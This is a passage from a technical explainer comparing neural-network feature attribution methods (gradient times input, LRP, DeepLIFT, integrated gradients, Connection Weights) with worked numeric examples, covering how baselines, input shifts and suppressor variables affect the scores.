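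Σₖ pₖ · Wᵢₖ · Wₖⱼ

where pₖ is the share of examples for which hidden unit k is on. This is the Connection Weights formula with each path weighted by how often its gate is on. Suppose that 80% of the examples in a dataset are at (2, 1) and 20% are at (1, 3). The average slopes of the two-unit network are then

x₁: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

x₂: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2

Connection Weights gives (0, 2), so it ranks the features the other way round and gives x₂ the opposite sign.

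Units that never switch on add nothing to the average slope. The extra unit in g has p = 0 on positive data, so the average slope is 1, the same as for the plain ReLU(x) that makes identical predictions. This helps explain why Pizarroso and colleagues found average slopes so stable when they retrained accurate networks. Networks that compute nearly the same function around the data tend to have similar slopes there, even when their weights are very different.

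With more hidden layers, the weight on a path is the share of examples for which all its gates are on at once. The shares for the individual gates do not determine this. If two gates are each on for half the examples, the path through both could be active for anywhere from none to half of the examples.

An average can also hide an important feature. Pizarroso and colleagues simulated data from the formula

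Y = X₁² − 0.5·X₂ + noise

and gave the network a third input, X₃, that had no effect. The slope for X₁ is about 2·X₁, which is positive for half the data and negative for the other half. Its average came out near zero, just like the average for X₃. The difference showed up in the standard deviation of the slopes, which was about 2 for X₁ and 0.03 for X₃.

*Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) avoids the cancellation by squaring the slopes before averaging them. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) points out that, even with squaring, a feature gets a low score if it matters a lot in a few examples and hardly at all in the rest.

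### Comparing two examples

People usually use local scores to find such differences between examples. Localised Connection Weights cannot reveal them, because a feature's score changes only with the feature's own value. Gradient times input can reveal them. For example, it gives x₁ a score of −2 at (1, 3) and 0 at (1, 1), even though x₁ has the same value at both points, because a small increase in x₁ lowers the output only at (1, 3).

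Gradient times input has the same limitation on a smaller scale. If two examples switch on the same units in a ReLU network, their slopes are identical, so only the input values can make their scores differ. But gradient times input has a separate set of slopes for each pattern of active units, whereas Connection Weights has one set for all examples.

Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict Madrid's daily electricity demand from the temperature and the type of day. The slope for temperature was positive in summer, when hotter days mean more air conditioning, and negative in winter, when colder days mean more heating. If the temperatures are standardised, a very cold day has a negative value and a very hot day a positive one. Gradient times input then gives temperature a positive score on both days, since a negative slope times a negative value is positive. Localised Connection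 Weights multiplies both values by the same number, so unless that number is zero, temperature gets a negative score on one of the two days, as if extreme weather had reduced demand.

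## How are relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients related to gradient times input?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also compute local scores for neural networks. Their inventors described them in very different terms, but Ancona and colleagues showed that the basic versions of all three multiply the input by something close to a gradient. In a ReLU network without biases and with an all-zero baseline, they give the same scores as gradient times input.

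The common form is

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Σ (weights along a path × g of each unit on the path)

where x′ is the baseline and the sum runs over every path from the feature to the output. Each method has its own rule for g. In the table, f is a unit's activation function, z is the value that the unit receives for the example, and z′ is the value that it receives for the baseline.

| Method | Baseline | g |
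|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | zero | f′(z), the slope |
| ε-LRP | zero | f(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | any | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) |
| Integrated gradients | any | f′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along a line from the baseline to the example |
| Localised Connection Weights | zero | 1 |

Ancona and colleagues did not include localised Connection Weights (the last row), but it fits the same form because it treats every unit as passing on its input unchanged.

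### LRP in a ReLU network

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output among the units one layer at a time, starting from the top. The output unit's "relevance" is its value. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units below in proportion to their contributions to its input. If unit j's input is zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, then unit i gets a fraction wⱼᵢxᵢ/zⱼ of j's relevance.

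In the two-unit network at (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the output is 3, so h₁ gets all the relevance. h₁ receives 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 3. So x₁ gets 4/3 × 3 = 4 and x₂ gets −1/3 × 3 = −1, the same as gradient times input.

The scores match because the 3s cancel. h₁ has a relevance equal to its activation, and the rule divides by the value that h₁ received, which is the same number for an active ReLU. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that this cancellation happens at every layer. Ancona and colleagues extended the proof to other activation functions:

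1. Suppose that each unit in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times a number Gⱼ, so Rⱼ = f(zⱼ) · Gⱼ. This is true of the output unit, with G = 1.
2. By the LRP rule, unit i in the layer below gets Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ/zⱼ) · f(zⱼ) · Gⱼ.
3. Since xᵢ appears in every term, Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · (f(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · Gⱼ.

The relevance in the lower layer is therefore also an activation times a number, and the same step can be repeated down to the inputs. The sum in the third line is the chain rule for gradients, with f(z)/z in place of the slope. For a ReLU, f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so the sum is the gradient.

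The proof assumes that zⱼ includes the bias, which then absorbs part of the relevance. It also assumes that the relevance starts at the output's value. Any other starting value multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which is why *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the two methods equivalent "within a scaling factor".

In practice, ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. An active ReLU with input z then passes on only z/(z + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 0.1, that is 97% when z = 3 but 33% when z = 0.05. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses this value of ε on ReLU networks and reports scores that resemble gradient times input but are smoother. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) considers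 gradient times input advantageous because it involves no division and so doesn't require choosing an ε.

The equivalence does not hold for every kind of LRP. Variants such as LRP-β and LRP-γ handle positive and negative contributions differently. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also treats these variants as modified gradients.

The equivalence also doesn't extend to every activation function. For tanh, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 it is 0.48, while the slope at that point is only 0.07, so ε-LRP gives much more credit to units on the flat part of the curve than gradient times input does. For a sigmoid, f(0) is 0.5 instead of 0, so the ratio becomes very large near zero. It is about 50 at z = 0.01 and −50 at z = −0.01, although the slope at both points is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful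 scores with sigmoid or with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is also nonzero at z = 0, and that the scores became concentrated on a few features.

### Saturation

Gradient times input gives a feature a score of zero if small changes to the feature no longer affect the output. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients avoid this by accounting for how the output changed between the baseline and the actual input.

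*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a version of DeepLIFT that runs the network on both the example and the baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the change in each unit's activation divided by the change in the value the unit received.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, leaves the units alone and averages the gradient of the whole network F:

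(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the example. The integral is feature i's average slope along that line, and the method multiplies it by how far the feature moved.

The one-ReLU network from the first section, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows the difference. Its output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so the true change is 1. The methods explain it as follows:

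- **Gradient times input** gives 0 × 2 = 0, because the unit is off at x = 2. ε-LRP also gives 0.
- **Localised Connection Weights** gives 2. The two weights on the only path are both −1, so their product is 1, and 1 × 2 = 2.
- **DeepLIFT** gives 1. The unit receives 1 at the baseline and −1 at the example, and its activation falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5, and 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.
- **Integrated gradients** gives 1. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1.

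| Method | x = 0.5 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change from x = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input and ε-LRP | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Localised Connection Weights | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

All the methods give correct scores until the unit switches off. After that, gradient times input leaves out the rise that has already happened, and localised Connection Weights scores the input as if the output were still rising.

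The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* describes a real image classifier that gave a probability of 0.999961 that a photograph showed a fireboat, although the gradient times input scores added up to only 0.000046. The scores also highlighted pixels under a bridge that seemed irrelevant. As the image was gradually brightened from black, the probability levelled off at about 20% of full brightness. Some of this flattening occurs because a probability cannot rise above 1, and explaining the value before the final activation function instead would remove that part.

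Biases can also make gradient times input scores far too large. For a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), the output and the score are both 0 at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1 and DeepLIFT gives a score of 0.1, but gradient times input gives 10.1. Shrikumar and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network trained to recognise patterns in simulated DNA. The gradient times input scores jumped when a stretch of DNA matched a pattern closely enough, then hardly rose for better matches, so weak matches could get unduly high scores.

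### When the methods agree

A ReLU network without biases cannot saturate like this between zero and an example, because no ReLU switches on or off along the line between them. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and its average equals the gradient at the example. So integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input.

In a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also gives the same scores as gradient times input. If there are no biases and f(0) = 0, every unit receives and outputs zero at the baseline. DeepLIFT's ratio (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) then becomes f(z)/z, which is the ratio ε-LRP uses and, for ReLUs, equals the slope. With tanh units and no biases, DeepLIFT still matches ε-LRP, but neither matches gradient times input.

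(Koenen and Wright write that DeepLIFT and gradient times input coincide whenever the baseline is zero and the activation function passes through the origin. The one-ReLU network meets both conditions, but DeepLIFT gives 1 at x = 2 and gradient times input gives 0. The statement also needs the network to have no biases and to use ReLUs.)

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) tested how much biases matter in practice. They trained each of three image classifiers twice on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, with and without biases. They measured the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

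| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

(A prediction counts as accurate if the right label is among the network's top five.)

The differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral. In ordinary networks, then, the choice between the two methods matters a great deal, despite their similar formulas. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points here, but Hesse and colleagues warn that this may not hold for every network. A network without biases must output zero for an all-zero input, which does not suit every task.

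### What completeness does and does not settle

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are both designed to satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients satisfies it because adding up the slope times the distance moved over every small step along the line gives the total change in the output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

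In a ReLU network, gradient times input leaves out the contribution of the biases. FullGrad (Srinivas and Fleuret) adds it back by giving each bias its own score, the bias times the gradient of the output with respect to it. The input and bias scores together always add up to the output, without requiring a baseline.

In the one-ReLU network at x = 2, FullGrad gives 0 to x, 0 to the bias inside the ReLU and 1 to the constant added at the end. The total is right, but someone who wants to know how x affected the output learns only that x has no effect at this point. For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the bias scores into maps, since each bias in a convolutional layer applies at every position in the image. They rescale these maps before adding them, so the values in the combined map no longer sum exactly to the output. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes FullGrad+, an extended version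 that also includes gradient times input maps for the layers inside the network.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6, and integrated gradients gives each input 3 by following a straight line from the baseline (0, 0). Raising x₁ from 0 to 2 first and then x₂ from 0 to 3 would also give complete scores, but all 6 would go to x₂ because the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

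The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of its two inputs, so its output at (1, 3) is 1. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all give a score of 1 to x₁, the input that limits the output, and 0 to x₂. Shrikumar and colleagues consider these scores misleading, because the output would be zero if either input were zero. They propose a second rule for DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

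Some networks, including ReLU networks, follow one linear formula in each region of the input space. For these networks, completeness can also conflict with the reasonable requirement that the scores depend only on the formula that applies at the example. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no set of feature scores can always meet both requirements. A linear formula with D features has D + 1 numbers, including its constant, and D scores cannot represent them all.

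Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The function is 3x₁ + x₂ at both points, so x₁ has the larger coefficient, but x₂ ranks first at (1.5, 1.5). This ranking correctly describes the change from zero, because x₂ had the larger coefficient for most of the path. It would mislead someone who wanted to know which input to change next.

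### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same scores. They call this implementation invariance. Gradient times input and integrated gradients have this property, because slopes depend only on the function. DeepLIFT does not. Their example is a pair of networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

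B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

A and B always give the same output, which is 1 at (3, 1). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for A but (2, −1) for B. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately, and multiplying these averages together does not generally give the average slope of the whole network.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also fails this test. They must mean a version that handles biases differently, because ε-LRP with the bias in the denominator equals gradient times input here and gives (3, −1) for both networks. Localised Connection Weights fails on a simpler pair. A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x for every input, as does one that passes x straight to the output, but their Connection Weights scores are 2 and 1 respectively.

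DeepLIFT's failure may not matter much in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that its scores were usually very close to those of integrated gradients, especially in simple models.

### Averaging over noise or over baselines

SmoothGrad times input makes many copies of an example, adds random noise to each, averages their gradients and multiplies the average by the original input. The averaging smooths out the jumps when a gate switches. In the one-ReLU network at x = 2, the method gives a score above zero only if some of the noisy copies fall below 1, so the result depends on how much noise the user adds. The scores don't necessarily add up to the output.

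Expected gradients avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines, usually examples drawn from the data. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with random baselines, the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. If half the baselines for the one-ReLU network are at x = 0 and half are at x = 2, the score at x = 2 is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. DeepSHAP similarly averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines.

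### Cost and multiplication

Gradient times input needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. ε-LRP needs the same, and DeepLIFT needs one more forward pass for the baseline. Both used to require special code for each type of layer, but with the common form a programmer can replace the slope of each activation function and use standard software to compute the rest. Localised Connection Weights needs even less computation, because once the matrices have been multiplied, each new example takes one multiplication per feature.

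The averaging methods need much more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations to come within 5% of the exact integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in the output and using more steps if they don't. For SmoothGrad, innsight uses 50 noisy copies by default. The extra computation matters most when someone computes scores at every step of training, for example to discourage a network from relying on certain features. Hesse and colleagues estimated that training a ResNet-50 this way would take about 130 times as long with expected gradients, using 32 baselines per example, as with gradient times input on a network without biases.

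DeepLIFT's speed comes at a price in networks that multiply activations together, such as LSTMs, an older type of network for text and other sequences. Ancona and colleagues found that it failed to give meaningful scores for an LSTM, and they used a small function to show that it loses completeness:

ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At (3, 2) the output is 2 × 2 = 4. If the multiplication keeps its ordinary gradient, as in their version, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline credits each input with the whole product, 4, for a total of 8. Integrated gradients gives about 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to 4.

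The 2016 version of DeepLIFT already had a rule for products that avoids this. It multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's values at the baseline and the example. Here that average is 1 for both factors, so each input gets 2 and the total is again 4. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply activations together, and researchers have adapted the backward rules for them.

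## What can mislead even when the model is linear?

In a linear model with an all-zero baseline, the methods in the last section all give a feature the same score, its coefficient times its value, and the scores satisfy completeness. This product can still mislead, because it depends on where zero falls on the feature's scale and can be large even when the feature carries no information about what the model is predicting.

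### One model in two units

Suppose that a model predicts some quantity y from the temperature in Celsius:

y = 2·C

The same model in Fahrenheit is

y = (10/9)·(F − 32) = (10/9)·F − 35.6

| Day | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Output y | Score in Celsius | Score in Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 35.6 |
| Mild | 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 55.6 |
| Hot | 30 | 86 | 60 | 60 | 95.6 |

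The two formulas give the same output every day, but on a freezing day the temperature scores 0 in Celsius and 35.6 in Fahrenheit. Both scores are complete, because the Fahrenheit formula's intercept of −35.6 makes up the difference. In kelvin, the same temperature would score 546.3.

Switching from metres to centimetres in the horsepower example left the product unchanged, but moving a unit's zero point changes it. Adding a constant m to every value of a feature with coefficient β leaves the coefficient the same, lowers the intercept by βm and raises every score for that feature by βm. The difference between two days' scores therefore stays the same, and the hot day scores 60 more than the freezing day in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the ranking of features can change. If humidity scores 20 on the freezing day, it ranks above temperature in Celsius and below it in Fahrenheit.

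### Shifting the inputs of a network

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran the same kind of test on a neural network. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images coded from −1 to 0. It has the same weights, but each first-layer bias absorbs the shift:

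b₂ = b₁ − w·m

where w contains the unit's weights and m is the constant added to the pixels, here −1 for each one. Every unit then receives exactly what it received before, so the two networks give identical outputs and both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly.

The gradients are identical too, but gradient times input gives different maps because it gives every pixel with value 0 a score of 0. In the first coding, those pixels are the black background. In the second, they are the whitest parts of the digit, and the background is −1, so it can get a nonzero score.

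Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also changed. With a black image as the baseline, it did not, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with everything else. But Kindermans and colleagues could defeat that baseline as well. They defined "black" as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, used for every pixel, so adding a checkerboard pattern to all the images made the checkerboard appear in the maps. They could even choose the map in advance. To make gradient times input produce a map s for an image x, one adds

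m = s / gradient − x

to every image, and adjusts the biases to match. They used a drawing of a cat, limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible, and got a cat as the explanation for a digit.

Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that a person looking at the shifted image would notice the cat. They are more worried about audio and text, where nobody can check the input by eye. They argue that a method should give the same scores for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance. Both maps can also be defended as correct, since each measures importance relative to a different zero: black in one coding and white in the other. Either way, a reader who sees only the picture and the map cannot tell which zero was used.

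### What zero stands for

The meaning of zero depends on how someone prepared the data:

- **Standardised features.** Zero is the average, and the score in a linear model becomes β times the distance from the average in the original units. Celsius and Fahrenheit then agree. If the average day is 10°C, or 50°F, the freezing day scores 2 × (0 − 10) = −20 in Celsius and (10/9) × (32 − 50) = −20 in Fahrenheit. But the score now depends on the dataset: where the average day is 20°C, the same freezing day scores −40.
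- **Pixels.** Zero is usually black. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) shows maps that mostly miss dark objects for this reason.
- **Angles.** *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) points out that an angle between −π and π can be zero without being absent. It describes a specific arrangement, like any other angle.
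- **Numbered categories.** If someone codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first always gets a score of zero. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) argues that a zero baseline makes the scores meaningless here.
- **Words.** A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and no word has an embedding of all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding as a baseline anyway. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance.

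The choice of coding can matter in practice. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a bright, translucent watermark. With the usual coding, the watermark raised the share of importance that all five attribution methods gave to the marked area. They then repeated the experiment with the brightest colour coded as 0 and the darkest as 1. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but with ε-LRP the watermark now lowered the share. With two of the other methods, it still raised the share.

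Categories often get one column each, a format called one-hot encoding. The column is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise, so an absent category always scores 0. Suppose a loan model adds 3 points if the loan is for a car, 1 if it is for furniture and −2 if it is for a business. An applicant who wants a car scores 0 for the business column, even though not asking for a business loan counts in their favour.

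People often drop one of the columns, because the others already determine it. This changes the scores without changing any prediction:

| Purpose | Score with all columns | Score without the car column | Score without the business column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Furniture | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Business | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Intercept | 0 | 3 | −2 |

The purpose "car" gets 3, 0 or 5 points depending on which purpose's column is dropped, a choice most users never see. Keeping all the columns doesn't determine the score either, because training could add 1 to the intercept and subtract 1 from each purpose's weight without changing any prediction.

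### Choosing a baseline

The remedy is to subtract a chosen baseline x′ and score each feature as

βᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

If the baseline is a particular temperature, such as 10°C, rather than a particular number, the score is the same in every unit. Similarly, in the loan example, if the three purposes are equally common and the baseline is the average of each column, the scores for a car applicant's columns add up to 2.33 in all three versions.

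For a linear model, no experiment can show which baseline is right, because each baseline gives an exact answer to a different question. The user has to choose one based on what they want to know. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* counts it as an advantage of an explicit baseline that it makes the question clear.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores describe the example alone. They add that this check is not enough, because very slight changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and it would still be an odd baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant. Ancona and colleagues describe a more basic problem. Most networks cannot run with a feature missing, so the baseline has to be a value the feature could take. An example that has that value then looks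 the same as one where the feature is absent.

The average is a common choice, but the average values may never occur together. This is harmless in a linear model, where the same formula applies everywhere, but a nonlinear network may give strange outputs at a point unlike anything in its training data.

For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes using a healthy version of the same patient's data as the baseline. It proves that if the healthy version differs from the real one only where there is disease, integrated gradients gives nonzero scores only there, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero everywhere else. Such a healthy version is hard to produce, and any other difference it introduces can also get a score.

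Tests on nonlinear networks have not found a good default baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs with three baselines. The method scored 0.16 with an all-zero image, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph, where higher is better. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines and found that their effects on the scores' stability depended on the image classifier. For tables of data, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* found no baseline that was best everywhere.

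### Why do methods disagree?

Different attribution methods often rank the features of the same example differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that the baseline is the main cause of the disagreement.

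They illustrate this by training a ReLU network on data from the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ has an average of 2. Gradient times input gives X₂ a score of about 2 in an average example. Integrated gradients with the average as its baseline gives about 0. Both describe the same effect, but someone ranking the features would place X₂ near the top with one method and near the bottom with the other.

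Koenen and Wright then ran simulations in which they knew each feature's true effect in every example. In each setting, they used 12 features, trained 200 networks and measured the correlation between each feature's scores and its true effects across 1,000 test examples. Correlation ignores any constant added to all of a feature's scores. Apart from plain gradients and the LRP variant LRP-αβ, the methods mostly agreed when the continuous features were standardised and the categories had a common encoding such as one-hot.

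When the features were not standardised, methods with a built-in zero baseline did worse as the relationships became less linear. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also did worse with a zero baseline, but using the average as the baseline corrected this. Dividing each feature by its largest absolute value did not help the zero-baseline methods, because a value of zero stays zero.

Even with standardised features, gradient times input correlated only moderately with nonlinear effects. Adding a constant to its scores could not have improved the correlation, so the error must have come from the slopes rather than the baseline. The claim that baselines cause most of the disagreement is therefore strongest for nearly linear models.

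In a last simulation, Koenen and Wright tested whether the scores could identify which features mattered at all. Only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and they checked whether those 10 had the largest absolute scores in each example. For linear effects, plain gradients were almost perfect, although they had been useless for measuring a feature's effect in a single example. Gradient times input generally did worse, because an important feature can have a value near zero in a particular example, which makes its product small however large its coefficient is.

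### Suppressor variables

Koenen and Wright generated all their features independently. Real features are often correlated, and this creates a problem that no fixed baseline can solve.

Take two sensors that measure brain activity. The first records the signal that a researcher is looking for, plus noise from the heartbeat. The second records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are (4, 3), the output is 1 and the scores are (4, −3). The second sensor gets a large score, although its reading alone contains no information about the signal.

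| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | (4, −3) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | (−2, 3) |

The signal and the output are the same in every row, but the scores change with the noise. In the last row, the sensor that contains the signal appears to count against the output. With a different baseline b, the second sensor's score would be −(x₂ − b), which is zero only when the noise equals b.

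Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition of a suppressor as a variable that is uncorrelated with the outcome but improves the fit of a regression when added. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would then correct blood pressure for age. Age would get a negative score, which a doctor could misread as evidence that older patients are at lower risk.

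A suppressor gets a large score when the informative feature contains a lot of noise and the suppressor is strongly correlated with that noise. In a slightly more general version of the example, the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear model then gives the suppressor x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on x₁. Multiplying this weight by x₂, which is typically about s₂ in size, gives a score of about c·s₁ in size.

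### Filters and patterns

The sensor example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Brain researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, then look at which parts of the brain it relies on. According to Gotsopoulos et al. (2018), they typically map either the weights or the weights multiplied by the inputs. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should come out.

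In the second example, two classes differ in the first channel but not in the second. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04, which is no better than chance. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by combining them, giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

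Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter and a pattern. The filter is the set of weights that extracts the signal from the channels. The pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to do two jobs, amplifying the signal and cancelling the noise, and nobody can tell from a weight alone which job it does. They show how to compute the pattern of a linear model with one output:

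aᵢ = cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the model's output, cov is the covariance and var is the variance. In the two-sensor example, the output equals the signal. If the signal and noise are independent, x₁ has a covariance with the output equal to the signal's variance, and x₂ has none. The filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0).

The formula needs data as well as weights, and the pattern describes the data more than the model. Suppose a third sensor also recorded the signal but had a weight of zero in the model. Its pattern value would be 1, even though changing its reading would never change the output.

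### PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use patterns to correct the product. They first split the input into signal and noise. For the example at (4, 3), weight times input becomes

(1, −1) × (4, 3) = (1, −1) × (1, 0) + (1, −1) × (3, 3) = (1, 0) + (3, −3)

where each multiplication is done feature by feature. The noise terms, 3 and −3, cancel in the output but not in the separate scores. Their method, PatternAttribution, keeps only the first part. In a linear model without an intercept, it gives feature i a score of

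wᵢ · aᵢ · ŷ

This gives (1, 0) in all three rows of the table above. The scores still add up to the output, and a sensor the model doesn't use scores zero because its weight is zero.

PatternAttribution also amounts to choosing a baseline, but it uses a separate one for each example. At (4, 3) the baseline is (3, 3), the noise without the signal, and in the last row it is (−3, −3). Adding a constant to the inputs doesn't change their covariances, so the method also passed the input-shift tests and did not produce the cat.

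For ReLU networks, it learns patterns for every unit, using separate averages for inputs that switch the unit on and inputs that don't. Learning these patterns for VGG-16, a large image classifier, took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each explanation needs only one backward pass.

Kindermans and colleagues measured how much information about each unit's output was left in the part of the input that a method treated as noise. In the higher layers of VGG-16, the weights were hardly better than a random direction as an estimate of the signal direction, while the learned patterns captured much more of the signal. They take this as a sign that much of the computation in deep networks serves to cancel noise.

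They also replaced patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches. The classifier's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution. The purely linear pattern, which is correct for linear models, beat only a random order and did worse than both weight times input and a method based on the weights alone. So the correction helped in a deep network only after it took the gates into account. This second test is weaker evidence about suppressors, because removing a suppressor also harms a model's predictions.

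### Tests with known answers

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested attribution methods on simulated data where the researchers knew which features were related to the outcome. Many popular methods did poorly, even with linear data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) then derived the scores for two features. Several methods necessarily gave the suppressor a nonzero score when the features were correlated. The methods that avoided this all used the correlations in the training data, not just the model.

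*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the tests to nonlinear problems. Its small images contain Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background, and the model has to tell a T from an L. When the background is smooth, pixels next to a shape help the model estimate the noise underneath it, so they act as suppressors.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) used these images to test PatternLocal. This method approximates the model near one example with a linear formula, then converts the formula's weights into a pattern. PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods tested and gave high scores to fewer background pixels.

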